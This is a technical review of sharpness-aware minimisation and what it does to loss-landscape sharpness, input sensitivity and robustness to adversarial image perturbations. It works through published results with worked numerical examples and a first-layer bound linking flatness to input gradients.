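# Sharpness-aware training: its effects on input sensitivity, adversarial robustness and explanation stability

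## Background: flat minima, the SAM update and attacks on inputs

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a neural network by searching for weights that keep the error on the training data low even after the weights change slightly, whereas ordinary training searches only for weights that give a low error. Researchers at Google and Alphabet introduced SAM in 2020 to improve accuracy on data the network had not seen. Later studies examine whether it also makes networks less sensitive to changes in their inputs and harder to fool deliberately, and whether it makes the explanations computed from them more stable.

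### The loss as a function of the weights

A network computes its output from an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and from adjustable numbers called the weights w. The training loss L(w) measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over the training examples. With the data fixed, the loss depends only on the weights and can be pictured as a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of steepest increase. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly estimates this gradient from a small batch of examples and takes a step in the opposite direction, with the learning rate η setting the length of the step. Adam is a common variant that adapts the step for each weight. Below, "standard training" means training with SGD or Adam on unmodified data.

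At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so the local shape of the landscape depends on second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix that collects them. For a small change v to the weights at a minimum,

L(w + v) ≈ L(w) + ½ vᵀHv.

The eigenvectors of H are the landscape's principal directions, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one of them. The worst change of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. A change in a random direction raises it, on average, by an amount proportional to the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. Both λ₁ and the trace are used to measure sharpness, the rate at which the training loss rises when the weights move, and a flat minimum is one with low sharpness. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, prove that penalising the worst-case rise selects different minima from penalising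 the average rise.

### Why flat minima were thought to generalise

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which every choice of weights gives a similarly small error and almost the same network function. A sharp minimum requires each weight to be specified to many digits, while a flat one allows rough values, so a network in a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe. By the minimum description length principle, it should therefore generalise better. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training algorithm that searched for large boxes of acceptable weights and tested it on 200 noisy data points, a task where even the best possible classifier errs 9.27% of the time. Ten conventionally trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate, while ten trained with the flat-minimum search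 were at most 0.25 points above it.

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, revived the idea to explain why networks trained on large batches did worse on new data. They trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. Both batch sizes led to a close fit to the training data, but the large-batch networks scored 0.2 to 5.3 points lower in test accuracy. To compare sharpness, they searched a tiny box around each solution for the largest relative increase in loss. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, this increase scored about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. The loss rose steeply along only a small share of directions, around 5% of the space in their example.

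This is a correlation, and it calls for caution because the same work also found a sharp minimum that generalised well. When Keskar and colleagues added heavy data augmentation (random flips, rotations and shifts of the training images), the large-batch version of that CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% test accuracy, against 89.8% for the small-batch version. The large-batch version still had a sharpness score of 469.

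A deeper objection is that sharpness can change without changing a network's outputs. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that for networks built from rectifier units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero), one can construct an equivalent network at an arbitrarily sharper minimum. For example, a two-weight network might multiply its input by a positive weight a, apply the rectifier, and multiply the result by b. For input 1 and target 1, the squared loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs for every input, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the minimum is a² + b², which is 2 and about 100 respectively. Raw curvature therefore cannot by itself determine how a network behaves on new data.

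*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that regularised training, including SAM, often ended in sharper minima, and that these could coincide with better generalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when training data are scarce. However, a large 2019 comparison of 40 candidate measures found that a sharpness-based measure correlated best with generalisation, which helped motivate SAM.

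### The SAM update

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, started from a bound on the expected loss on new data. With high probability, and under some technical conditions, that loss is no greater than the highest training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². They replaced the second term with an ordinary penalty on large weights and arrived at the objective

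min over w of [ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) ] + λ‖w‖₂².

The inner maximisation searches for the small weight change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation searches for weights at which the loss stays low even after that change. The weight radius ρ limits the size of the change; 0.05 worked well as a default. Sharpness is the inner maximum minus L(w), so the objective penalises both the loss and its sharpness.

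Keskar and colleagues had written down almost the same min-max problem four years earlier and judged a direct solution too expensive. The SAM algorithm makes it affordable by replacing the inner search with a single step. Each update goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇L(w) on the current batch and climb to the nearby point w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, return to w, and take the descent step from there: w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖).

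The climb is temporary and serves only to supply a different gradient for the descent. The approximations in this procedure affect which kind of sharpness SAM reduces.

A small example shows what the substitution does. The loss ½(10w₁² + w₂²) is ten times more curved along w₁ than along w₂, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and trace 11. At the starting point (1, 1), the gradient is (10, 1), with length about 10.05. With η = 0.05, plain gradient descent moves to (0.50, 0.95). With the same η and ρ = 0.1, SAM first climbs by 0.1 × (10, 1)/10.05, to about (1.0995, 1.00995), where the gradient is about (10.995, 1.00995). It then subtracts 0.05 times that gradient from the original point and lands at about (0.450, 0.9495).

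SAM has moved 0.05 farther than plain descent along the steep direction and 0.0005 farther along the shallow one. The ratio is 100 rather than 10 because curvature enters twice. It makes the gradient ten times larger along w₁ and also makes it grow ten times faster there during the climb. This valley has the same Hessian everywhere, so no step can reach a flatter region. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and the extra movement can take the weights towards a flatter region.

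SAM needs two gradient computations per update where SGD needs one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. To compensate, Foret and colleagues gave each run without SAM up to twice as many passes through the data and kept its better score. SAM still had lower error on nearly every task. With strong data augmentation, the test error of a WideResNet (a broad convolutional network) fell from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 16.1% to 12.8% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the error of a 152-layer residual network fell from 20.3% to 18.4%. Gains were smaller for models that already used strong regularisation of other kinds. The error of one such model fell from 10.6% to 10.3% on CIFAR-100.

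SAM also helped with corrupted training labels. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly flipped, SGD reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test data and SAM reached 77.9%. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of sharpness, was about 24 at the end of training without SAM and 1.0 with it. SAM generalised better when each small subset of a batch received its own weight perturbation than when a larger set of examples shared one, a finding that did not follow from the original bound.

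### Changing the inputs

All of this concerns changes to the weights. The same backpropagation that computes the weight gradient can also compute the input gradient, which is the derivative of the network's output or loss with respect to its input. For an image, the input gradient contains one number per pixel value, the rate at which the output or loss changes with that value. The norm of the input gradient measures local input sensitivity. Input curvature, given by the input Hessian, is how fast the input gradient changes as the input changes.

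An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition, in which an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x is any valid input within distance ε of x to which the network assigns a different class. The attack budget ε is hard to interpret without knowing which norm measures the distance. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may spread out or concentrate on a few pixels.

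Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too much like linear functions of many inputs. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the worst direction shifts its output by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is about 0.96, although each pixel value changes by only about 3% of its range. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

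That reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger, repeated version of FGSM. It takes many small steps that increase the loss and, after any step that exceeds the budget, brings the image back within it.

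PGD can still fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Croce and Hein traced some failures to its fixed step size and others to the loss it maximizes. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the input gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks almost to zero, which leaves PGD with little information about how to change the input. A network can thus have a small input gradient just because it is confident, without being any harder to fool. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines two PGD variants that adjust their own step sizes, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients. Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs altered by a stated attack within a stated budget, and clean accuracy is accuracy on the unmodified inputs. On more than 50 published models, Croce and Hein measured lower robust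 accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Robust accuracy measured with FGSM or PGD alone may therefore be too high.

The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 128/255. The ℓ∞ budget allows every colour channel of every pixel to change by up to eight intensity levels out of 255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at this strength is unrealistic, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. Much of the evidence on SAM uses far smaller budgets. An ℓ2 budget of 32/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by little more than half an intensity level. A network can do well at that budget and fail almost completely at the usual one.

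Adversarial training is the most direct defence. At each step it attacks the current training images, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, with PGD as the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, both at ℓ∞ 8/255. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training.

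The input gradient is also used to explain predictions. An attribution map gives each input feature a score for its contribution to a prediction, so a user can see, for instance, which pixels led a network to report a tumour. Many methods compute these scores from the input gradient, and the simplest uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. Where input curvature is high, a barely visible change to the image can greatly alter the map without changing the prediction.

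### Two kinds of perturbation

Written side by side, SAM and adversarial training look like the same recipe with the perturbation in a different place. Leaving out the weight penalty, their objectives are

SAM: min over w of the average of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v; x, y)

Adversarial training: min over w of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y),

where y is the correct label, v a change to the weights and δ a change to the input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, who report that SAM alone raises robust accuracy, build their intuition on this resemblance. Consider one linear layer that computes Wx. Changing the input adds Wδ to its output, and changing the weights by V adds Vx. The later layers receive an altered signal either way, so weights that tolerate one alteration may tolerate the other.

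The resemblance has limits. An attacker chooses a new δ for each image, whereas SAM applies one weight change to every image in a batch or sub-batch. SAM can also change all the layers at once, while the attacker directly affects only the first layer, and the radii ρ and ε are lengths in different spaces. Keskar and colleagues had already distinguished robustness "to the data" from robustness "to the solution". When they tried adversarial training, which perturbs inputs, on their large-batch networks, sharpness stayed close to its original level. It is therefore not obvious that training against changed weights should protect a network from changed inputs.

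## What SAM changes in the loss landscape

If SAM makes a network less sensitive to its inputs, it must do so through the weights it selects. These weights usually lie in flatter minima, as the name suggests. But SAM approximates the search its objective calls for with a single uphill step, and this shortcut affects which kind of sharpness it reduces. Experiments also show that SAM can improve accuracy or lower sharpness without doing the other.

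### Three notions of sharpness

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Each is the rise in loss after a step of length ρ from the current weights, but the direction of the step differs.

| Notion | Direction of the step | Minima it favours when ρ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-direction sharpness | The direction that raises the loss most | Those with the lowest largest eigenvalue, λ₁ |
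| Ascent-direction sharpness | The direction of the gradient | Those with the lowest smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Average-direction sharpness | Random, averaged over all directions | Those with the lowest trace |

SAM's objective contains worst-direction sharpness, but its uphill step measures ascent-direction sharpness. The generalization guarantee that motivated SAM relies on average-direction sharpness, which is never larger than worst-direction sharpness.

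For the worst and average directions, the right-hand column follows from the second-order approximation given earlier. Ascent-direction sharpness behaves differently because the gradient has no direction at the minimum, but there are points arbitrarily close to it where the gradient lies along the direction of smallest non-zero curvature. An optimiser that truly minimised ascent-direction sharpness would move towards such points and would not penalise the more curved directions.

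SAM avoids this problem by accident, because it treats the uphill direction as fixed when it computes the descent gradient and so does not minimise ascent-direction sharpness either. Wen and colleagues prove that full-batch SAM, which computes each gradient on the whole training set, reduces λ₁. Their proof assumes that ρ and η are small, that λ₁ exceeds the next eigenvalue, and that the minima form a smooth connected surface in weight space, as expected when a network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data.

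Training then has two phases. At first SAM behaves like ordinary gradient descent and comes within a distance of order ηρ of the surface. The second phase is much slower and takes a number of steps of order 1/(ηρ²). If u is the direction of the gradient, the gradient at the top of the climb is approximately

∇L(w + ρu) ≈ ∇L(w) + ρHu + ½ρ²∇(uᵀHu),

where the last term holds u fixed. The first two terms point across the surface of minima, to a close approximation, and make the weights bounce from one side to the other. Only the last term moves them appreciably along the surface, towards lower values of uᵀHu, the curvature along u. When u is the top eigenvector, uᵀHu equals λ₁, and SAM slowly descends on λ₁ itself.

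The valley ½(10w₁² + w₂²) from the earlier example, again with η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, shows why the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector. Near the bottom, the climb of length 0.1 is longer than the remaining distance to the minimum, so SAM overshoots along the steep direction. The weights end up alternating between (0.033, 0) and (−0.033, 0), while any displacement along w₂ shrinks to zero. At both points the gradient lies exactly along w₁, the direction with eigenvalue 10. Wen and colleagues prove this alignment for quadratic losses from almost every starting point, then extend it to general losses.

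With a batch size of one, SAM reduces the trace instead. If a network with a single output fits an example exactly, the Hessian of that example's loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue, and the gradient automatically aligns with its eigenvector. Each step lowers this eigenvalue for the example drawn, which on average lowers the trace of the full Hessian over many steps. All three predictions held on a test problem with four weights. Full-batch SAM found the minimum with the lowest λ₁, SAM with a batch size of one found the lowest trace, and direct minimisation of ascent-direction sharpness found the lowest bottom eigenvalue.

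The alignment can fail at the intermediate batch sizes used in ordinary training, because two batches may have different top eigenvectors and no single set of weights can then align the gradients of both. It is therefore unclear from the theory whether practical SAM mainly lowers λ₁, the trace or some mixture. A bound that depends on one of them need not tighten when the other falls.

### Why the climb has a fixed length

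The drift along the surface of minima depends on normalisation, which many theoretical papers drop for convenience. SAM divides the gradient by its length before climbing, so the climb always covers a distance ρ. In unnormalised SAM, the climb is ρ∇L(w), which shrinks with the gradient. Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023), in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, compared both versions with gradient descent.

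The simplest case is a loss ℓ(ab) that depends on the product of two weights and is lowest when the product is zero. Every point on either axis is then a minimum. On the b-axis the curvature is proportional to b², so the flattest minimum is the origin. Gradient descent, unnormalised SAM and SAM all soon approach the b-axis, but they travel different distances along it. When the learning rate η is large enough to affect where they stop, gradient descent stops near b² = 2/η, and unnormalised SAM stops near (1 + ρb²)b² = 2/η. For η = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, this gives b ≈ 2.2 and b ≈ 1.9. SAM continues until it is close to the origin.

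A single step shows why. Near the b-axis, a is tiny and the gradient points almost entirely along a. A normalised climb still moves the weights to about (ρ, b), where the gradient has a component ρℓ′(ρb) along b, so the descent step lowers b. This push does not fade as a shrinks, whereas for the other two methods the corresponding component is proportional to a² and vanishes as the weights settle.

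Normalisation also keeps training stable. On a quadratic loss with largest curvature β, gradient descent converges for any learning rate η below 2/β, and at those rates SAM stays near the minimum for any fixed ρ. Unnormalised SAM can diverge once η exceeds 2/(β + ρβ²). In the valley above, with β = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 for gradient descent and SAM, and 0.1 for unnormalised SAM.

Dai and colleagues then started an 18-layer residual network at a deliberately bad minimum for CIFAR-10, where it classified every training image correctly but only 48% of test images. Gradient descent left test accuracy at 48%, while SAM kept raising it and held training accuracy at 100%. Unnormalised SAM got stuck when ρ was small and left the region of minima when ρ was larger. From a less artificial minimum, found by full-batch gradient descent, SAM also kept improving and unnormalised SAM again got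 stuck.

### The last few epochs

SAM can find a flatter minimum within a few epochs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, trained networks with SGD up to a chosen epoch and with SAM from then on. They kept the initial weights, batch order and total number of epochs the same. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using SAM in only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it throughout. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also dropped abruptly. Other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern.

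The reverse order worked poorly, and flatness gained early in training did not last once SAM stopped. In the main experiments, networks trained with SAM for 80% of the epochs and with SGD for the rest fell well short of full SAM training in accuracy and flatness. When a small fully connected network was switched from full-batch SAM to gradient descent, λ₁ rose rapidly to about 2/η, the level it reached under gradient descent alone.

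Zhou and colleagues explain the late effect through stability. SGD can remain near a minimum only if the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues is below a limit K, which rises with the batch size and falls with the square of the learning rate. Let r be that sum divided by K, so that SGD requires r ≤ 1. Their condition for SAM, in its unnormalised form, can be rearranged as

r + (ρ/η)²r² ≤ 1.

If ρ equals η, the largest allowed r falls from 1 to about 0.62. SGD tends to finish close to its own limit, so the minimum it found becomes unstable when SAM takes over. The loss briefly rises exponentially, and the weights then settle in a flatter part of the same valley. In the experiments, there was no loss barrier along the straight line between the two solutions.

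This account does not rely on the normalisation that Dai and colleagues found essential, and Zhou and colleagues observed the same late improvement when they trained with unnormalised SAM. Normalisation probably matters most where the gradient has almost vanished, which would reconcile these findings. With noisy batches and a larger learning rate, the gradient may stay large enough for an unnormalised ascent step to have an effect.

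Adversarial training showed a similar pattern. Networks that switched from SGD to adversarial training at epoch 180, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, matched the robust accuracy of networks trained adversarially from the start.

### Accuracy without flatness

In the switching experiments, flatness and accuracy improved together, but this does not show that one caused the other. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, examined how strongly the two are correlated in modern networks. They used adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight to change in proportion to its size. This avoids the problem Dinh and colleagues raised, that rescaling the weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp. When weight changes are scaled by weight size, the largest eigenvalue is 2 for both of the equivalent networks in the earlier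 two-weight example.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and other regularisation. They ranked the models by sharpness and by test error, then counted how often the two rankings agreed on a pair of models. The correlation was close to zero or negative. Across their wider experiments, which included fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness tended to correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases the sharper models made fewer errors on images or text that differed from the training data.

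A comparison across training recipes cannot rule out that lower sharpness helps within a single recipe. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, where they changed only SAM's climb. Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale intermediate values to a standard mean and spread, then multiply them by a trainable scale and add a trainable shift. (The normalised step discussed above is unrelated.) The scales and shifts typically make up about 0.1% of a network's parameters. Müller and colleagues let the climb change only these parameters, while the descent step still updated all the weights.

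On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet reached 80.7% test accuracy with SGD, 83.1% with ordinary SAM and 84.2% with the normalisation-only version. A small vision transformer gained more, going from 64.7% with ordinary SAM to 69.8% with the normalisation-only version. Perturbing fewer parameters does not by itself explain the benefit. In the WideResNet, perturbing an equally small set of weights gave 81.0% accuracy when the set was random and 83.1% when it was chosen for its estimated influence on the output.

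The normalisation-only networks were also sharper. At one radius, the adaptive sharpness of the WideResNet was 0.20 after SGD, 0.14 after ordinary SAM and 0.30 after normalisation-only SAM, so the most accurate of the three networks was also the sharpest. This is stronger evidence against a link between sharpness and accuracy than a weak correlation would be, because the architecture, data and base optimiser stayed the same. It does not show that sharpness is irrelevant, since ordinary SAM both reduced sharpness and improved accuracy. Perturbing only the normalisation parameters also did not always give the best accuracy. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, the best result, 78.1%, came from a SAM variant that perturbed all the weights, compared with 77.9% when the same variant perturbed only the normalisation parameters.

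Normalisation-only SAM also kept SAM's gain in robustness. Müller and colleagues attacked vision transformers trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, one sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Accuracy under attack was 15.0% after training with AdamW (a version of Adam with a modified weight penalty), 29.7% with ordinary SAM and 32.5% with normalisation-only SAM. They measured sharpness on a different architecture, so these figures do not show that the most robust transformer was also the sharpest.

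Even ordinary SAM does not lower every measure of sharpness. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams often found sharper minima after SAM, with increases even in measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling. They suggest that a network may need a sharper minimum to represent a more complex function. They found no level of sharpness that was best across tasks and architectures.

### Features of lower rank

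SAM also changes a network's features, the intermediate values that the network computes from an input. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) collected the features of many images at a given layer and measured the feature rank, the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance. A low rank means that the features vary mainly along a few directions.

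In 18-layer residual networks trained on three image datasets, SAM reduced the feature rank throughout training. The rank kept falling as ρ grew, even once ρ was large enough to harm test accuracy. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rank at the last block was 680 with standard training and 617 with SAM. Halfway through the layers of a larger transformer, SAM lowered the rank from 387 to 250. One exception was an MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions or attention, where SAM raised the rank from 301 to 477 three quarters of the way through the layers.

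In a two-layer ReLU network, SAM reduces feature rank partly by driving many hidden units to zero, which removes the directions they contributed. The causes are more complicated in deeper networks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues imposed low-rank features directly, generalisation on natural data did not improve, so low rank looks more like a by-product of SAM than the source of its accuracy.

Müller and colleagues also found lower feature ranks in a WideResNet, with 4,004 after SGD, 3,798 after ordinary SAM and 3,728 after the normalisation-only version, so the rank fell even where sharpness rose. A lower rank does not by itself make a network less sensitive to its inputs, because the features can still change quickly along the remaining directions.

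### Lower sharpness through the outputs

In language models trained from scratch, by contrast, SAM lowers sharpness but usually makes accuracy worse. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained such models on web text and found that SAM usually did worse than AdamW. SAM had already helped with fine-tuning, where the weights move only a short distance.

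To find out why, they examined what SAM penalises. For small ρ, its update is close to gradient descent on L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so it favours weights where the gradient is short. The chain rule splits that gradient into two factors,

∇L = Jᵀe.

Here J describes how the network's raw output scores, or logits, change with the weights, and e describes how the loss changes with the logits. For the usual cross-entropy loss, e is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. SAM can therefore reduce the penalty in two ways, which Singh and colleagues call the functional path and the logit path. The functional path changes J, which alters how the learned function depends on its weights. The logit path changes e, which can amount to adjusting the outputs. The logit path offers a shortcut because the curvature it acts on shrinks as the network grows more confident, whether or not its predictions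 are correct.

During training with AdamW, the logit and functional contributions to the penalty gradient soon became similar in size in vision transformers. In language models, the logit path accounted for almost the entire penalty gradient after the first few steps. The two contributions also tended to point in opposing directions, so a step that followed the logit path could work against the functional one.

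The table gives their results for a language model with 23.9 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. Lower evaluation loss means better predictions of held-out text.

| Training method | Evaluation loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

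SAM reached the lowest λ₁ of the four methods but also the worst loss. The differences in loss were small, but repeated runs differed only in about the fourth decimal place. SAM got rapidly worse as ρ increased, and the trend suggested that the best value of ρ was zero, which means not using SAM.

The last two rows show the remedies. Functional-SAM computes J at the top of the climb but keeps e from the starting point, which removes the logit path from the update. Preconditioning rescales the climb for each weight using statistics that AdamW already collects, so that the climb and the descent measure distance in the same way. The combination beat AdamW at every size tested, with a loss of 2.61 against 2.63 at 1.2 billion parameters. Ordinary SAM failed numerically at that size. In a shorter training run, Singh and colleagues avoided the failure by increasing ρ gradually, but SAM then only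 equalled AdamW. All methods ran for the same number of steps, so the improved versions still used about twice as much computation as AdamW.

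## The first-layer argument: how flat minima can bound the input gradient

Changing a linear layer's input can have the same effect on later layers as changing the layer's weights. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, apply this idea to the first layer. They derive an inequality between sharpness and the input gradient for squared loss and a perfect fit to the training data.

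### From the weight gradient to the input gradient

Suppose that a network has a single output f(x) and that its first layer computes W₁x. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to that product. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂W₁ = gxᵀ and ∇ₓf = W₁ᵀg.

The vector g appears in both expressions. The length of gxᵀ is exactly ‖g‖‖x‖. The length of W₁ᵀg is at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Eliminating g gives

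‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∂f/∂W₁‖.

This step requires no assumptions about the loss or training. Most architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, begin with such a product.

Squared loss connects the weight gradient to sharpness. If L = (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over n training examples, the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ [∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ)],

with all derivatives taken with respect to the weights. At a minimum that fits every example exactly, f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero and the second term disappears. The trace of H is then the mean squared length of the weight gradient. The first-layer weights are only some of the weights, so their gradient is no longer than the full one, and

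(1/n) Σ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) · tr H.

The left-hand side is the mean squared input gradient on the training data. It uses the gradient of the model's output rather than the loss, because when the model fits the data exactly, the input gradient of the squared loss is zero at every training point, however steep the function is there.

The right side of the bound measures sharpness by the trace of H, whereas full-batch SAM lowers λ₁. If the model has one output and fits the training data exactly, H has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so the trace can be as large as nλ₁. Lowering λ₁ alone may therefore do little to tighten the bound.

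### Correlations under SGD

To explain the behaviour of SGD, Ma and Ying showed that the stability condition it must meet to remain near a minimum also limits the weight gradients there. In their simplest result, the trace of the Hessian is at most 2p/η for a network with p weights and learning rate η. Stronger stability conditions give limits that also tighten as the batch size falls. Large learning rates and small batches should therefore lead to small weight gradients and, through the first layer, to small input gradients.

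They tested this prediction with a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, then varied the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1, using five runs per setting. After 100,000 steps, they compared the root-mean-square weight gradient with the root-mean-square input gradient. Scatter plots showed a strong correlation between the two on both datasets, and runs with large learning rates and small batches tended to have low values for both gradients. A residual network on part of CIFAR-100 gave similar results.

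The tasks were small, with 5,000 images from five FashionMNIST classes and 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. More importantly, the experiments varied only SGD's learning rate and batch size and did not test SAM. The inequality holds at any exact-fit minimum, including one that SAM finds, but the correlation might not hold for SAM, because learning rate and batch size could affect the input gradient in ways unrelated to sharpness.

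### A test with two weights

The model f(x) = uvx, with first-layer weight u and second-layer weight v, shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose it is trained on the single input x = 1 with target 1. Every minimum has uv = 1 and so computes the same function, f(x) = x, with input gradient 1. The weight gradient is (v, u), which makes the Hessian trace u² + v². Since ‖W₁‖ is |u| and ‖x‖ is 1, the bound on the squared input gradient is u²(u² + v²).

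| Weights (u, v) | Hessian trace | Squared input gradient | Bound from sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, ½) | 4.25 | 1 | 17 |
| (½, 2) | 4.25 | 1 | 1.06 |

Moving from (2, ½) to (1, 1) cuts the sharpness by more than half but doesn't change the input sensitivity. Moving from (½, 2) to (1, 1) cuts the sharpness by the same amount, but the bound loosens from 1.06 to 2. At minima where u is very small, the bound is almost exact even though the sharpness is very large.

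Expanding the bound shows why. Because uv = 1, the bound equals 1 + u⁴. The 1 comes from the first-layer weight and is the correct value. The u⁴ comes from the second-layer weight, whose gradient entered the bound when the full weight gradient replaced the first-layer gradient.

Flatness still limits the input gradient in this model. Since |uv| is never more than (u² + v²)/2, the input gradient at a minimum with trace T is at most T/2. If the target were 10 instead of 1, the input gradient would be 10 and the trace would be at least 20. A steep function therefore cannot have a very flat minimum, but a network can move to a flatter minimum without its function becoming less steep.

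### Other gaps

The factor ‖W₁‖ can grow during training. Enlarging the first layer and shrinking the next, as in the example from Dinh and colleagues, leaves the outputs unchanged. Ma and Ying argue that SGD avoids such unbalanced solutions because gradient descent with small steps nearly preserves the balance between adjacent layers. In their FashionMNIST network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 at the start to 2.01 after 10,000 steps and levelled off at about 2.27. The bound contains ‖W₁‖², so this growth alone loosened it almost fivefold.

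Small inputs cause a similar problem, because the shortest training input sets the denominator. If 99 inputs have length 10 and one has length 1, the factor 1/min‖xᵢ‖² is 1, a hundred times its value without the outlier. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, replace this factor with the average of 1/‖xᵢ‖², which is about 0.02 for these inputs. Their bound then applies to the mean input gradient instead of the mean square. Rescaling every input to the same length would also solve the problem but would erase information such as the overall brightness of an image.

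Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, and the trace then no longer equals the mean squared weight gradient. With two classes, let z be the logit for the correct class relative to the other, and p the probability that the network gives the correct class. In the trace, the squared weight gradient of z is multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.0066 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10. Doubling the last layer's weights takes z from 5 to 10 and doubles the input gradient of z. The squared weight gradient grows at most fourfold, while the multiplier shrinks about 146-fold. In a rectifier network, the minimum therefore becomes at least 35 times flatter even though the function becomes twice as steep.

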